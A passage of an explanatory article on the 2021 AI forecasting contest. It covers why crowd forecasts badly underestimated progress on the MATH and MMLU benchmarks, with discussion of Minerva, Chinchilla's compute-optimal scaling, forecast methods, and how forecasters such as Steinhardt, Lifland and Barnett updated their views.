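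In *A Neural Network Solves and Generates Mathematics Problems by Program Synthesis*, Drori, Tran and colleagues (2021) used Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write computer code. They turned each mathematics question into a programming task, had Codex write a program, and ran the program to get the answer. The January 2022 version of the paper reported 100% on a random sample of MATH questions. The 30 May version reported 81.1% on 90 questions, presumably 73 correct answers.

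If either score had counted, the crowd's error would have been even larger. Both versions were on arXiv before the deadline, which was enough under the rules. The journal version, *A neural network solves, explains, and generates university math problems* (Drori, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), came out on 2 August, after the deadline. Steinhardt's review gave the result as 50.3% without discussing this work, so his reasons for leaving it out can only be inferred.

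The best reason is that the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop. In January, they reworded questions and prompted Codex again until it reached the right answer. In May, they added solved examples to the input until the answer was correct. If a solver has a 30% chance on each independent attempt, allowing it up to five attempts and stopping when it is right raises its chance to 83%. Minerva's results show how much this can matter. The 62-billion-parameter version scored 43.4% with voting, but at least one of its 256 solutions had the right final answer on 84.5% of problems.

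The sample was also a problem. Its 90 questions were less than 2% of the test set and covered six of the seven MATH subjects, all but geometry. Random error alone would not have changed the result much, since the standard error on 81.1% is about 4 points, but a score on a selected part of the benchmark can't be treated as a score on the whole benchmark.

Another objection comes from *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022), which argues that SymPy, a software package for algebra, and not Codex, did the actual solving. This is a fair criticism of the claim that a neural network had solved the problems, but a weaker reason to exclude the score from the contest, whose rules did not mention code. The objection does not apply to the 25.5% that text-davinci-002 got in the same work without using programs, though that score came from the same small sample.

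On the strictest reading, the record on 29 June was still 6.9%, so the crowd's forecast of 12.7% was 5.8 points too high. That is weak evidence that the crowd was too optimistic, because without a new record any forecast of progress would have been too high. The record was also never close to 12.7%, since it stayed at 6.9% for more than a year and then jumped straight to 50.3%.

The one-day difference matters a lot for scoring the 2022 forecast but much less for judging the crowd's view of AI progress. Even without Minerva, a public OpenAI model with no special mathematical training could already score 19.1%, well above the forecast, though nobody had published a full test. If Minerva's result had come out a day later, it would have counted toward the next forecast year instead, and it was already 29 points above the crowd's forecast for the end of that year.

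### From GPT-3 to Chinchilla on MMLU

DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, passed the MMLU score forecast for June 2022 six months early, in December 2021, and beat its own score in March 2022. The MMLU result therefore did not depend on the exact deadline.

The first of these models was Gopher, which scored 60.0%. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) introduced it and compared it directly with the Hypermind forecasts. The paper gives the crowd's forecast for June 2023 as 63.4%, a figure that accounts of the contest itself show only on a chart. Gopher therefore put progress between six and eighteen months ahead of the forecast. DeepMind may have been further ahead, because it had assembled Gopher's training data by November 2020, nine months before the contest opened. It could well have had the unpublished model while forecasters were predicting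 when such a model would exist.

Gopher had 280 billion parameters, 1.6 times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion, and trained on about the same amount of text. It scored 16 points higher, which is a lot for the difference in size. Rae and colleagues credited both scale and the training data, which they had filtered for quality and had a larger share of books than GPT-3's.

The gains were mostly in subjects that depend on knowledge. On high school psychology, a Gopher model with 7.1 billion parameters scored 31.4% and the full model scored 81.8%. On high school mathematics the scores were 23.0% and 23.7%, no better than guessing. Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to produce breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical reasoning. PaLM's MATH scores later fit that conclusion, and Minerva overcame the limit through changes to its training data and the way it answered.

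Chinchilla, DeepMind's next model, scored 67.5% with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. It came out of an investigation by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, into how developers should spend a fixed amount of computing power. They can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text, and the cost is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

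where $C$ is the number of calculations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For the same cost, a model a quarter of the size can train on four times as much text.

To find the best balance, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed the computing budget, varied the size, and measured how well each model predicted text. Very small models did badly because they had too little capacity, very large ones did badly because they saw too little text, and the best size lay in between. Repeating this at nine budgets showed how the best size grew. They also fitted a formula to the results:

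$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction error, so lower is better. $E$ is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it sees more text. If we substitute $D = C/6N$ and look for the lowest error, the best choice satisfies

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

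At that point, making the model 1% larger would help as much as training it on 1% more text. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal, as they were here, the best $N$ and $D$ both grow with the square root of the computing power. With ten times as much computing power, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, however long. This made short runs look worse than they needed to be and distorted the estimate of how much text to use. Most developers had followed a similar approach,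 enlarging their models but still training them on around 300 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.5% |

Chinchilla was trained to test the new advice, using about the same computing power as Gopher. It did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average score was 67.6% in the paper's detailed results. Corrected for guessing, that is about 57%, compared with 43% for the crowd's forecast.

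The comparison with Gopher is good evidence for the new balance, but it covers only one pair of large models. Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in its training algorithm and, slightly, in how it split text into tokens, so the better balance may not account for the whole gain. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which made its training data more likely to include test questions. Hoffmann and colleagues raised this concern about some of their other tests but considered it less serious for MMLU.

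Later research has broadly supported the main finding. Work discussed in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, also found that model size and training data should grow roughly in proportion, though fewer tokens per parameter are best for higher-quality text. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as an empirical calibration, minimizes only the cost of training. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers now often train them for much longer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 200 billion under Chinchilla's rule, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025).

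Gopher's MMLU score was only 2.9 points above the forecast. Most of the crowd's error came from Chinchilla, which scored higher than Gopher without using more computing power. A forecaster who correctly predicted how much companies would spend on training could still have failed to predict this improvement.

### The vision benchmarks and the question of safety

Something Something v2 consists of short videos of people doing simple things with everyday objects, such as pushing something from left to right. The system has to identify the action, and recognizing the objects is not enough because the same action appears with many different objects. The best score was 2.3 points above the forecast, a small error compared with those on the language benchmarks.

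The pictures in CIFAR-10 fall into ten categories, including cats, ships and trucks. Modern systems easily recognize the unaltered pictures. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a system classifies correctly under every alteration an attacker tries, and these alterations can be too slight for a person to notice. The best score was 66.6%, so an attacker could make the best system misclassify about a third of the pictures. This was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast.

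Steinhardt found this "somewhat worrying". He thought the results suggested that machine learning systems' capabilities were improving quickly and their safety properties slowly. Robustness matters for safety because people may rely on a system when someone is trying to make it fail. A spam filter or face recognition system that works only on unaltered inputs offers little protection against an attacker.

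One benchmark is weak evidence for such a general claim, though. The CIFAR-10 result was inside the crowd's 90% credible interval, and a shortfall of 3.8 points could easily be chance. The shortfall is also relative to a forecast, so it may reflect an overly optimistic forecast as much as slow research. Comparing it directly with the 37.6-point gap on MATH is especially problematic, because models had barely begun to solve MATH problems but already classified most CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

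The CIFAR-10 models were also a different kind of system from language models like Minerva. They classify tiny images, and their weakness to altered pixels is little evidence of whether a language model would give dangerous advice or follow its instructions. To test Steinhardt's claim properly, forecasters would have needed to predict both capabilities and several safety measures for the same kinds of models. The contest had only one robustness question and none about the safety of language models.

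## Summer and autumn 2022: competing explanations of the miss

In his July 2022 review, Steinhardt considered three reasons the miss might reflect poor forecasting rather than surprising progress: the prizes were small, Hypermind's software restricted the curves forecasters could draw, and the forecasters may not have been skilled enough. He found all three plausible but thought progress had been surprising even after allowing for them. Lifland had already criticized the fixed prize pool, and other readers of the review thought the forecasters had overlooked how fast scores rise on new benchmarks.

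### Small prizes and a fixed pool

The average participant could expect about $20 per forecast. A serious forecast for MATH required reading the benchmark's paper, finding out what the large labs were working on and guessing how soon someone would apply it to mathematics. Few people would do that for $20, and many may have quickly extrapolated from 6.9% instead.

Steinhardt replied that he had paid Samotsvety a high hourly rate and its forecast was also too low. That is only one group, but Hypermind's own history gives a much larger test. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) analyzed 1,141 of the company's prediction markets from 2014 to 2026. People trade with play money, and the best traders share a few thousand euros a year. Prizes totaled €72,000 over the whole period, or about €63 per market. The Berkeley contest offered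 an average of $1,250 for each benchmark and date, roughly 20 times as much.

The cheap markets were still reliable. In a reliable market, events priced at a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Servan-Schreiber sorted the trades into bands five percentage points wide and compared the prices in each band with how often the events happened. The average gap was just under one percentage point.

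An older experiment gave a similar result. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, found that play-money forecasts of American football games on NewsFutures were as good as real-money forecasts on TradeSports. Servan-Schreiber worked for NewsFutures at the time and later co-founded Hypermind, so he had a commercial interest in both findings, but Hypermind has published the trading data behind the recent one.

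These results carry over only partly to the Berkeley contest. Football fans follow the sport for fun, and about nine in ten of the Hypermind markets covered politics, economics or business, which many people read about anyway. Only 4% covered science, technology or health. Pay probably matters more when the useful information is in technical papers. Traders can also react to news until a market closes, but the Berkeley contest stopped taking forecasts at the end of September 2021, so nobody could revise a forecast when DeepMind published Gopher that December.

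Low pay also doesn't explain the direction of the error. Careless forecasters should guess too high about as often as too low, so averaging many guesses should remove much of the error. For the crowd's forecast to be 37.6 points too low, most forecasters must have shared a mistaken belief about how progress would go.

Discussion might have corrected that belief, but Lifland complained that, with a fixed prize pool, anyone who explained a good forecast was helping competitors. If one participant had known how quickly models had mastered earlier language benchmarks, the others might never have heard about it.

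But sharing reasons can also spread mistakes. A commenter under Steinhardt's review asked how well the contest met the conditions for a wise crowd set out by the writer James Surowiecki, one of which is that people form their opinions independently. A lack of discussion helps keep opinions independent. Lifland did share his reasoning, which favored slower progress than the crowd expected, so anyone he persuaded would have made a less accurate forecast.

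Participants in a later tournament discussed their forecasts, including one on the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030. According to a commenter on the Planned Obsolescence essay, the experts' estimates were initially much higher than the superforecasters', but the experts lowered them after the discussion. The commenter thought the experts' initial estimates were already too low and their revised ones were much worse. More discussion in the Berkeley contest could have helped, but there is little reason to be confident that it would have.

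### Whether the forecasters lacked skill

Steinhardt gave two versions of the skill explanation. The best forecasters may have stayed away, or the questions may have been too different from the geopolitical ones that most forecasters practice on. But he argued that the crowd had done better than he had, and probably better than most machine learning researchers, so it wasn't missing "an obvious domain-specific skill".

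This is good evidence that knowing more about machine learning would not automatically have helped. It is weaker evidence that the forecasters were skilled, because they and the researchers could both have made the mistake of assuming that progress on MATH would be gradual. In that case, the forecasters needed only to assume a somewhat faster gradual rise to beat the researchers.

In July 2022, after a workshop on long-term forecasting in Oxford, a member of Samotsvety wrote that short-term forecasting has a strong bias toward "things will remain the same" and doubted that this suits technology. The bias is often useful in politics, since most governments that look shaky this month are still in office next month. Forecasters who have learned it from hundreds of geopolitical questions may wrongly apply it to technology.

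A simple bias toward the status quo doesn't fit Hypermind's record, though. Of the yes-or-no markets that Servan-Schreiber examined, 62% ended in "no". On his version of Brier's quadratic rule, in which lower scores are better, always predicting "no" with certainty would have scored 0.767, worse than the 0.5 for calling every question fifty-fifty. Hypermind's traders scored 0.222.

The crowd expected the MATH record to almost double in ten months and to grow more than sevenfold by 2025, so here too it didn't assume that little would change. But people can expect a lot of change and still assume that it will come steadily, and the crowd didn't allow for a sudden jump.

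### The limit on the width of forecasts

Hypermind capped the standard deviation on some questions, so its forecasts may have looked more confident than the forecasters were. One way to check how much this mattered is to ask how wide the crowd's forecasts would have had to be for the results to fall inside them. A 90% credible interval ends at the 95th percentile, which on a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the center. The smallest standard deviation that would have been enough is therefore

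$$\sigma = \frac{\text{result} - \text{central forecast}}{1.645}.$$

| | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 57.1% | 12.7% |
| Result | 67.5% | 50.3% |
| Standard deviation needed | 6.3 points | 22.9 points |
| Probability this puts below the 2021 record | 10% | 40% |
| Probability this puts below zero | almost none | 29% |

For MMLU, the required curve is reasonable. It wastes about 10% of its probability on scores below the existing record of 48.9%, but a slight skew to the right would fix that. Someone who expected 57% and thought 67% was barely possible would have drawn a similar curve.

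The cap applied to each person's curve, but the crowd forecast could still be wider because disagreement widens it. If the software had limited each curve to a standard deviation of 4 points, for example, the crowd forecast would still have reached 6.3 points with a standard deviation of 4.9 points among the centers of the curves. The crowd's MMLU forecast was therefore too narrow partly because its members agreed with one another, which the software did not force them to do.

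Lifland, who had complained about the cap in his notes on MMLU, thought there was about a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the result inside his own interval. He thought they might also have brought it inside the crowd's. Wider limits would not have changed the central forecast, which was 10.4 points too low.

A wider bell curve would not have solved the problem for MATH, because it would have put 29% of its probability on scores below zero and another 11% between zero and the record GPT-2 had already set. The forecast needed a long right tail and almost no left tail. Lifland said he would probably have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus allows, but he was 90% sure he would still have missed.

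The crowd would have needed different beliefs as well as a different tool. Suppose its forecast had been a skewed curve starting at the old record of 6.9%, with a median of 12.7% and a 95th percentile of 50.3%. If the gain over the record followed a log-normal distribution (a standard choice for quantities with a long right tail), this curve would give about a 25% chance of a score above 20%, which the crowd had thought extremely unlikely. The cap is a decent partial explanation for the miss on MMLU but a poor one for the miss on MATH.

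### Why a new benchmark calls for a wide forecast

People's estimates often stay too close to the first number they see, a tendency known as anchoring. The MATH forecasters could see the record at the time, 6.9%, and their forecasts look like steady growth from it.

Simple anchoring should have made all the forecasts too low, but the one for CIFAR-10 robust accuracy was too high. The crowd forecast 70.4%, and the actual record was 66.6%. Since the record could only rise, it must have started at or below 66.6%, so the crowd predicted a larger gain than researchers achieved. Nobody asked a second group to forecast without seeing the current scores, so the size of any anchoring effect is unknown.

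A better version of this explanation is that 6.9% was a misleading starting point. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, argued this in a comment on Steinhardt's review. In 2021, people had tried only a few models and methods on MATH, and the scores were so low that they revealed little. GPT-2 might have failed to understand the questions, or it might have understood many of them but been too bad at arithmetic to answer. In the second case, a model that could reliably do elementary algebra would suddenly solve many of the problems.

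Evans thought forecasters should therefore have spread their probability much more widely. He would still have given scores above 95% a very low probability, but he thought even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance. He acknowledged that this was hindsight and that he had not made such a forecast himself.

His example was LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to guess the last word of a story passage. For *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) chose passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. Evans recalled that the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year, which is close to what happened on MATH. The jump may have been even larger, because Paperno and colleagues reported that none of the state-of-the-art language models they tested scored above 1%. The 7.3% presumably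 came from a simpler method of guessing.

In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, a follow-up to his review, Steinhardt found a similar pattern in a chart of past progress on several other benchmarks. Many had huge gains almost immediately and slower ones later. On one, the top score rose from 67% to 86% within two months, then took another four months to pass 90%.

Minerva's results on GSM8k, a set of grade school word problems, support Evans's explanation. Users of the forum LessWrong wondered why a model that did so well on competition problems had barely improved the GSM8k record.

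| Benchmark | Previous record | How it was set | Minerva | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 74.5% | PaLM, 540 billion parameters, with majority voting | 78.5% | 4.0 points |
| MATH | 6.9% | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, one answer per problem | 50.3% | 43.4 points |

One user pointed out that the previous records came from very different models. On GSM8k, Google had already used an enormous model and taken a vote among its answers, which left only a small gain for Minerva. The MATH record came from a small, outdated model, so Minerva's gain there reflected several years of progress. GSM8k also had less room for improvement, but this doesn't fully explain its smaller gain, since Minerva eliminated 16% of the remaining errors on GSM8k and 47% on MATH.

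If progress on a new benchmark comes in jumps, a forecast curve with a single peak is the wrong shape. Either nobody makes a serious attempt before the deadline and the record stays near 6.9%, or somebody does and the record could end up almost anywhere. The crowd's central forecast of 12.7% fell between these two outcomes.

Allowing for a jump would have lowered a forecaster's score only slightly if no jump came. A forecaster following Evans's advice might give a 5% chance to benchmark results above 80% and spread probability at the same rate down to 20%. That puts 20% on a jump above 20% and 80% below it. Another forecaster might put only 1% on a jump, also spread evenly, and 99% below it. If their curves have the same shape below 20%, the first forecaster's score under the logarithmic rule is 0.21 lower than the second's without a jump and 3.0 higher with one. The first forecast does better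 on average if the chance of a jump is above about 7%.

It is hard to know what the right number was in 2021. LAMBADA, GLUE and SuperGLUE all suggest something well above 7%, but people remember these benchmarks because models improved on them so quickly, and are less likely to cite ones on which scores hardly moved for years. Evans suggested collecting data from many benchmarks to get a proper base rate, and Lifland wrote that he hadn't seen a thorough analysis.

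The argument also explains the miss on MATH much better than the miss on MMLU. OpenAI's largest model had already been tested on MMLU by August 2021 and had scored well above chance. MMLU forecasters therefore had a reasonable idea of what a large language model could do, but they still expected too little from the next ones.

### Would machine learning researchers have done worse?

Steinhardt claimed that the median machine learning researcher would probably have been even more wrong than the crowd. He acknowledged that there were no advance forecasts to check this against. He based the claim on having expected slower progress than the crowd himself, and on his belief that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did.

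The first step is well supported, because Steinhardt wrote about his surprise at the crowd's forecasts in August 2021, before anyone knew the results. The second rests mostly on impressions. Steinhardt described his own views as "somewhat more aggressive" than the median researcher's, while some of his students said "much more aggressive". The students knew his opinions well but had no better way than he did of measuring everyone else's. He also recalled that when the group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do, and that he had been somewhat worried about this himself.

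Cotra and Piper looked into the question in 2023 and found no similar advance predictions from other researchers. The closest substitute they discuss is a 2016 survey of machine learning experts by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. According to Planned Obsolescence, the experts' forecasts were reasonably good overall, but progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. When Grace repeated the survey in mid-2022, the experts again predicted that some language tasks would take years, but models could do them within months.

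This fits Steinhardt's claim, but the surveys asked about milestones such as writing a history essay, not scores on MATH or MMLU. They also didn't include the Hypermind forecasters, so they can't show which group was further off. The MATH paper is more direct evidence, since it stated that larger models alone would not be enough. But someone could believe that and still expect researchers to find better methods within a year.

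Steinhardt is probably right about the direction, though nobody can say how far off the median researcher would have been. The median may not be the most useful comparison, because thousands of researchers had no connection to large language models, while a few dozen at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI were building them and could see unpublished results. Those few dozen might have forecast much better than the crowd. Steinhardt invited researchers who wanted to "defend their honor" to register forecasts for the following year.

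### Who changed their minds

The first reactions came from people reading about Minerva on LessWrong. The person who posted the news called some of the results "terrifyingly impressive" and asked whether their alarm was justified. Another reader saw the results as support for an earlier prediction that chain-of-thought reasoning in large language models would be enough for general intelligence, without further deep insights.

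Others were less convinced. One noticed that a Minerva solution published by Google gave the variance of the first $n$ natural numbers as $(n^2-1)/12$ without deriving it. The formula is correct, but this reader, who had a mathematics degree, didn't know it and suspected that the model had memorized facts that are useful in contests but hardly anywhere else. Google had found little evidence that Minerva was recalling whole solutions, but a model can work through a new problem and still depend on an unusual stock of formulas.

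Readers also argued about what it meant for Minerva to be below human performance. The 62-billion-parameter version had scored 57% on Poland's national mathematics exam, the same as the national average in 2021, and the largest version had scored 65%. Some thought these scores suggested that Minerva had reached the level of an average person. Others replied that the exam was the basic version, which many students only want to pass.

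Steinhardt's review had a stronger effect on some readers than the Minerva announcement did. One commenter wrote that the review had made them feel "more doomy about AI risk" than any other LessWrong post that year, "perhaps for no particularly good reason". The commenter was disturbed that Steinhardt, Lifland and Samotsvety had all given a tiny chance to something that then happened.

Lifland gave numbers for how much his views had changed. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

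| Lifland's forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | a little over 10% | about 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | about 2060 | about 2050 |
| Median date for AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2047 | 2033 |

The forecast most closely related to MATH changed the most, by 14 years. His median for transformative AI changed by about ten years, which he attributed partly to other things, including the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster. He was still somewhat skeptical that larger versions of GPT would lead to general intelligence, but less so than before. He said he had no clear way to turn a benchmark score into a date and was adjusting by how surprised he felt, a method he called "very brittle".

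One reader thought Lifland should go further, because all the forecasts had been wrong in the same direction. Lifland replied that these were only a few data points. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence of the opposite error, that forecasters expected too much progress. He considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh that finding.

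In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu listed seven achievements in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered to bet that no more than one of them would happen by a given date. The list included a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator, above 80% on every MMLU subject, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that could reliably load and unload a dishwasher. Two people accepted. Barnett and Besiroglu risked $500 to win $500 in a bet running through the end of 2025, and $500 to win $1,500 in another running through the end of 2029.

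After Minerva, Barnett put his chance of winning at 50% for the first bet, where he risked $500 to win $500, and 25% for the second, where he risked $500 to win $1,500. Those are the break-even probabilities, so he no longer expected to profit from either bet. He had offered them less than three months earlier because he thought they favored him.

Barnett said the main thing he had learned was that MATH was relatively easy. He did not conclude that AI was much better at mathematics than he had thought, and he said his median date for general AI had moved by only a few years. He had relied on other people's descriptions of the benchmark, including its authors', but had now downloaded and read the problems himself. Many were routine, and some were simple enough for the calculation website Wolfram Alpha to solve. He later estimated that about 80% of the problems needed no sophisticated mathematical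 intuition.

He also thought the 6.9% record had been low because nobody had fine-tuned a model larger than GPT-2. That is not quite right, since the MATH paper included a fine-tuned GPT-3, but he shared Evans's broader point that the record was weak evidence of what large models could do.

One of Barnett's opponents in the bet drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The opponent argued that if existing models already had much of the ability to solve MATH problems, and needed only better prompts and cleaner data to bring it out, then AI had been further along than people realized and Barnett should have shortened his timelines more. The opponent offered a second bet on something harder than MATH, but Barnett declined because he didn't want to spend time looking for a good replacement.

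Each explanation was partly right. PaLM scored only 8.8% despite its size, so asking a large model to solve the problems was not enough to bring out the ability. But a modest amount of further training brought out much of it, which is hard to explain if the model had to learn mathematics from nothing. Barnett's claim that MATH was easy also needs qualifying, because a computer science PhD student had scored only 40% in an hour. The problems were the same in 2021, so anyone forecasting MATH could have reached Barnett's conclusion then by reading a few dozen of them.

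By December 2022, Barnett's views had changed much more. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he put his median date for transformative AI at about 2047. He defined that date as the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or something equally significant happens. He later said that his estimate had been around 2070 two years earlier. His reasons for the change included his experience with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just released, his own forecasting model, which had a median of 2037, and a similar shift in almost everyone else's estimates. The MATH result wasn't on his list, but the first reason on it was closely related. He had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, in which a single mistake can ruin the answer, and he no longer thought this was a strong barrier.

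## July 2022 to June 2023: new forecasts and the second results

Steinhardt invited other researchers to register forecasts for June 2023, then published his own, dated 17 July 2022. He developed them in a one-hour meeting of his research group, whose members listed considerations, looked up facts, wrote down first guesses, discussed them and revised them. Metaculus users were forecasting the same two scores, and Hypermind accepted new forecasts until 14 August.

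| Median forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | 21% | 63.4% |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | about 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| **Result** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

The Hypermind crowd had tripled its forecast for MATH but raised its forecast for MMLU by only 9 points. Steinhardt explained how he reached his numbers, so both his reasoning and his medians can be compared with what happened.

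### Adding up improvements to Minerva

For MATH, Steinhardt asked how far a large lab could improve on Minerva's 50.3% if it tried, and guessed how much each obvious change would add.

| Change | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose among solutions | 8 points, possibly 25 |
| More mathematical training | 5 points |
| A better balance between model size and training text, as in Chinchilla | 4 points |
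| Better chain-of-thought prompting | 3 to 5 points, possibly 10 |
| A larger model | about 2 points |

Some of these guesses had numbers behind them. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva produced at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution on 68% or more of the problems, but voting picked the right answer on only 43.4%. A perfect way of choosing would therefore have added about 25 points. The 4 points for a better balance came from Minerva's own gains with size. Making the model 8.7 times larger had added about 7 points, and Steinhardt judged that training in Chinchilla's style was worth a fourfold increase in size. If each doubling adds the same amount, that gives

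$$7 \times \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 8.7} \approx 4.5 \text{ points.}$$

He based his guess for more mathematical training mostly on intuition, though he noted that the largest Minerva model had been trained on only 26 billion of the 38.5 billion tokens Google had collected.

The gains he found easy to imagine add up to between 22 and 24 points. His median forecast was a gain of 21 points, assuming some large organization worked on the problem. He gave a 25% chance to a gain of less than 14 points and a 20% chance to a gain of more than 28.

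Adding gains in this way can overestimate the total because the improvements overlap. A better model gets more problems right by voting alone, which leaves fewer for a better method of choosing answers to correct. It can also underestimate the total, because the list contains only improvements that a group could think of in an hour.

### Extrapolating from past progress

Steinhardt also looked at the trend. The record on MATH had risen from 6.9% on 5 March 2021 to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, which he put at 2.9 points a month. That period is nearly 16 months long, so the correct figure is about 2.7:

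$$\frac{50.3 - 6.9}{15.8} \approx 2.7.$$

Another year at his rate would have brought the record to 85%. He expected progress to slow, as it usually had on other benchmarks after a large first gain, and guessed that it would continue at 60% of the earlier pace, which gave him 71%. His error in the rate made little difference, since the correct rate would have given him 70%.

The trend is less reliable than it looks, because the record stayed at 6.9% until the last day of the period and then jumped. If Google had announced the model six months earlier, the calculation would have given 4.4 points a month. The 60% was also a guess, and Steinhardt could have defended 40% or 80% about as well.

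He then considered the chance that nothing much would happen. Since the start of 2019, he counted six language models that had set records across many tasks, from GPT-2 to PaLM, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive independently and at a constant average rate, their number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is

$$e^{-1.7} \approx 18\%.$$

Steinhardt estimated that about 1.1 papers a year advanced the state of the art in mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of none in a year. If the two were independent, there would be only a 6% chance that neither appeared. He raised this to 12%, because a slow year for one would probably be a slow year for the other and because a lab might not test its new model on MATH.

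Assuming a constant rate probably made these figures too high, because three of the six language models had come out between December 2021 and April 2022. At a rate of three a year, the chance of a year without one falls to 5%.

From this he arrived at a median of 71%. He then looked at Metaculus, where the median was 74%, and moved his own to 73%. His final forecast gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and a 10% chance to one above 90%. The actual score was 69.6%, so his original median was slightly closer, though one result is no reason to ignore other forecasters. Because he adjusted his MATH forecast after seeing Metaculus's, the two are not independent successes.

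### Why MMLU was "already" at 74.2%

The official MMLU record in July 2022 was Chinchilla's 67.5%. Minerva had no score on the whole benchmark, but Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, the research paper on Minerva, reported its score on the science, technology and mathematics subjects. These make up 19 of the 57. Minerva got 75.0% on them and Chinchilla 54.9%. Someone who used Minerva for those 19 subjects and Chinchilla for the other 38 would therefore score about

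$$67.5 + \frac{19}{57}(75.0 - 54.9) = 74.2\%.$$

Such a combination would have been easy to run, since MMLU already sorts its questions by subject. Nobody had published one, and the two models belonged to different labs, Google and DeepMind. Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that some lab would combine the two models' strengths within the year. More than half of the extra 6.7 points came from having Minerva write out its reasoning 16 times per question and taking the most common answer. With one answer per question, Minerva scored 63.9%, which would bring the combined score to only 70.5%.

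Even so, the calculation is a strong argument against Hypermind's median of 72.5%. A forecaster who accepted that number had to think that the labs would probably fail to match, within a year, what their existing models could collectively do. Steinhardt wrote in July that the number seemed too low. Hypermind's forecasters had almost a month left to respond, but their final forecast was still far too low.

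Steinhardt estimated that the MMLU record had been rising by 1.2 points a month, about the average from GPT-3 to Chinchilla. He expected less of a slowdown than on MATH because labs had already made several serious attempts at MMLU, so he assumed progress would continue at 75% of the earlier pace. That added 10.8 points over a year to his starting point of 74.2%, giving 85%. When he instead counted further known improvements, he got 79%. After allowing for an 18% chance that no new leading model would appear, he settled on a median of 82%, with a 25% chance of more than 89%.

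This reasoning counted some progress twice, because the trend of 1.2 points a month already included gains from better models and methods, and Steinhardt added a full year of it on top of the gain from Minerva. Starting from the official record of 67.5%, the same trend leads to 78%. The double counting happened to move his forecast closer to the result.

### GPT-4 and the 86.4%

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released in March 2023, gave GPT-4's MMLU score as 86.4%. OpenAI used the original few-shot procedure, so the model answered without writing out its reasoning, voting among several attempts or looking anything up. OpenAI tested the base version, before the further training that turned it into a chatbot.

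The best earlier score in OpenAI's comparison was 75.2%, from Google's Flan-PaLM, a fine-tuned version of PaLM. Corrected for guessing, GPT-4's score means it could answer about 82% of the questions, compared with 57% for Chinchilla. GPT-4's uncorrected score was within 4 points of the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for experts.

Steinhardt had correctly predicted that most of the improvement would come from better general-purpose models. He had also expected some help from chain-of-thought prompting, which OpenAI didn't use for this test. He concluded that the gain came mainly from scale. That is likely, but outsiders can't verify it, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power it used.

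OpenAI checked whether GPT-4 had seen the questions by comparing 1,000 randomly chosen MMLU questions with the training data, and found an overlap of about 0.6%. If GPT-4 got all of those questions right only because it had memorized them, that would have raised its score by less than a point. The small overlap also makes it unlikely that OpenAI had trained the model specifically on MMLU, which the contest's rules prohibited.

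While outsiders were extrapolating from published scores, OpenAI had a better method for some of its own forecasts. It trained a series of small models in the same way as GPT-4 and fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^b + c,$$

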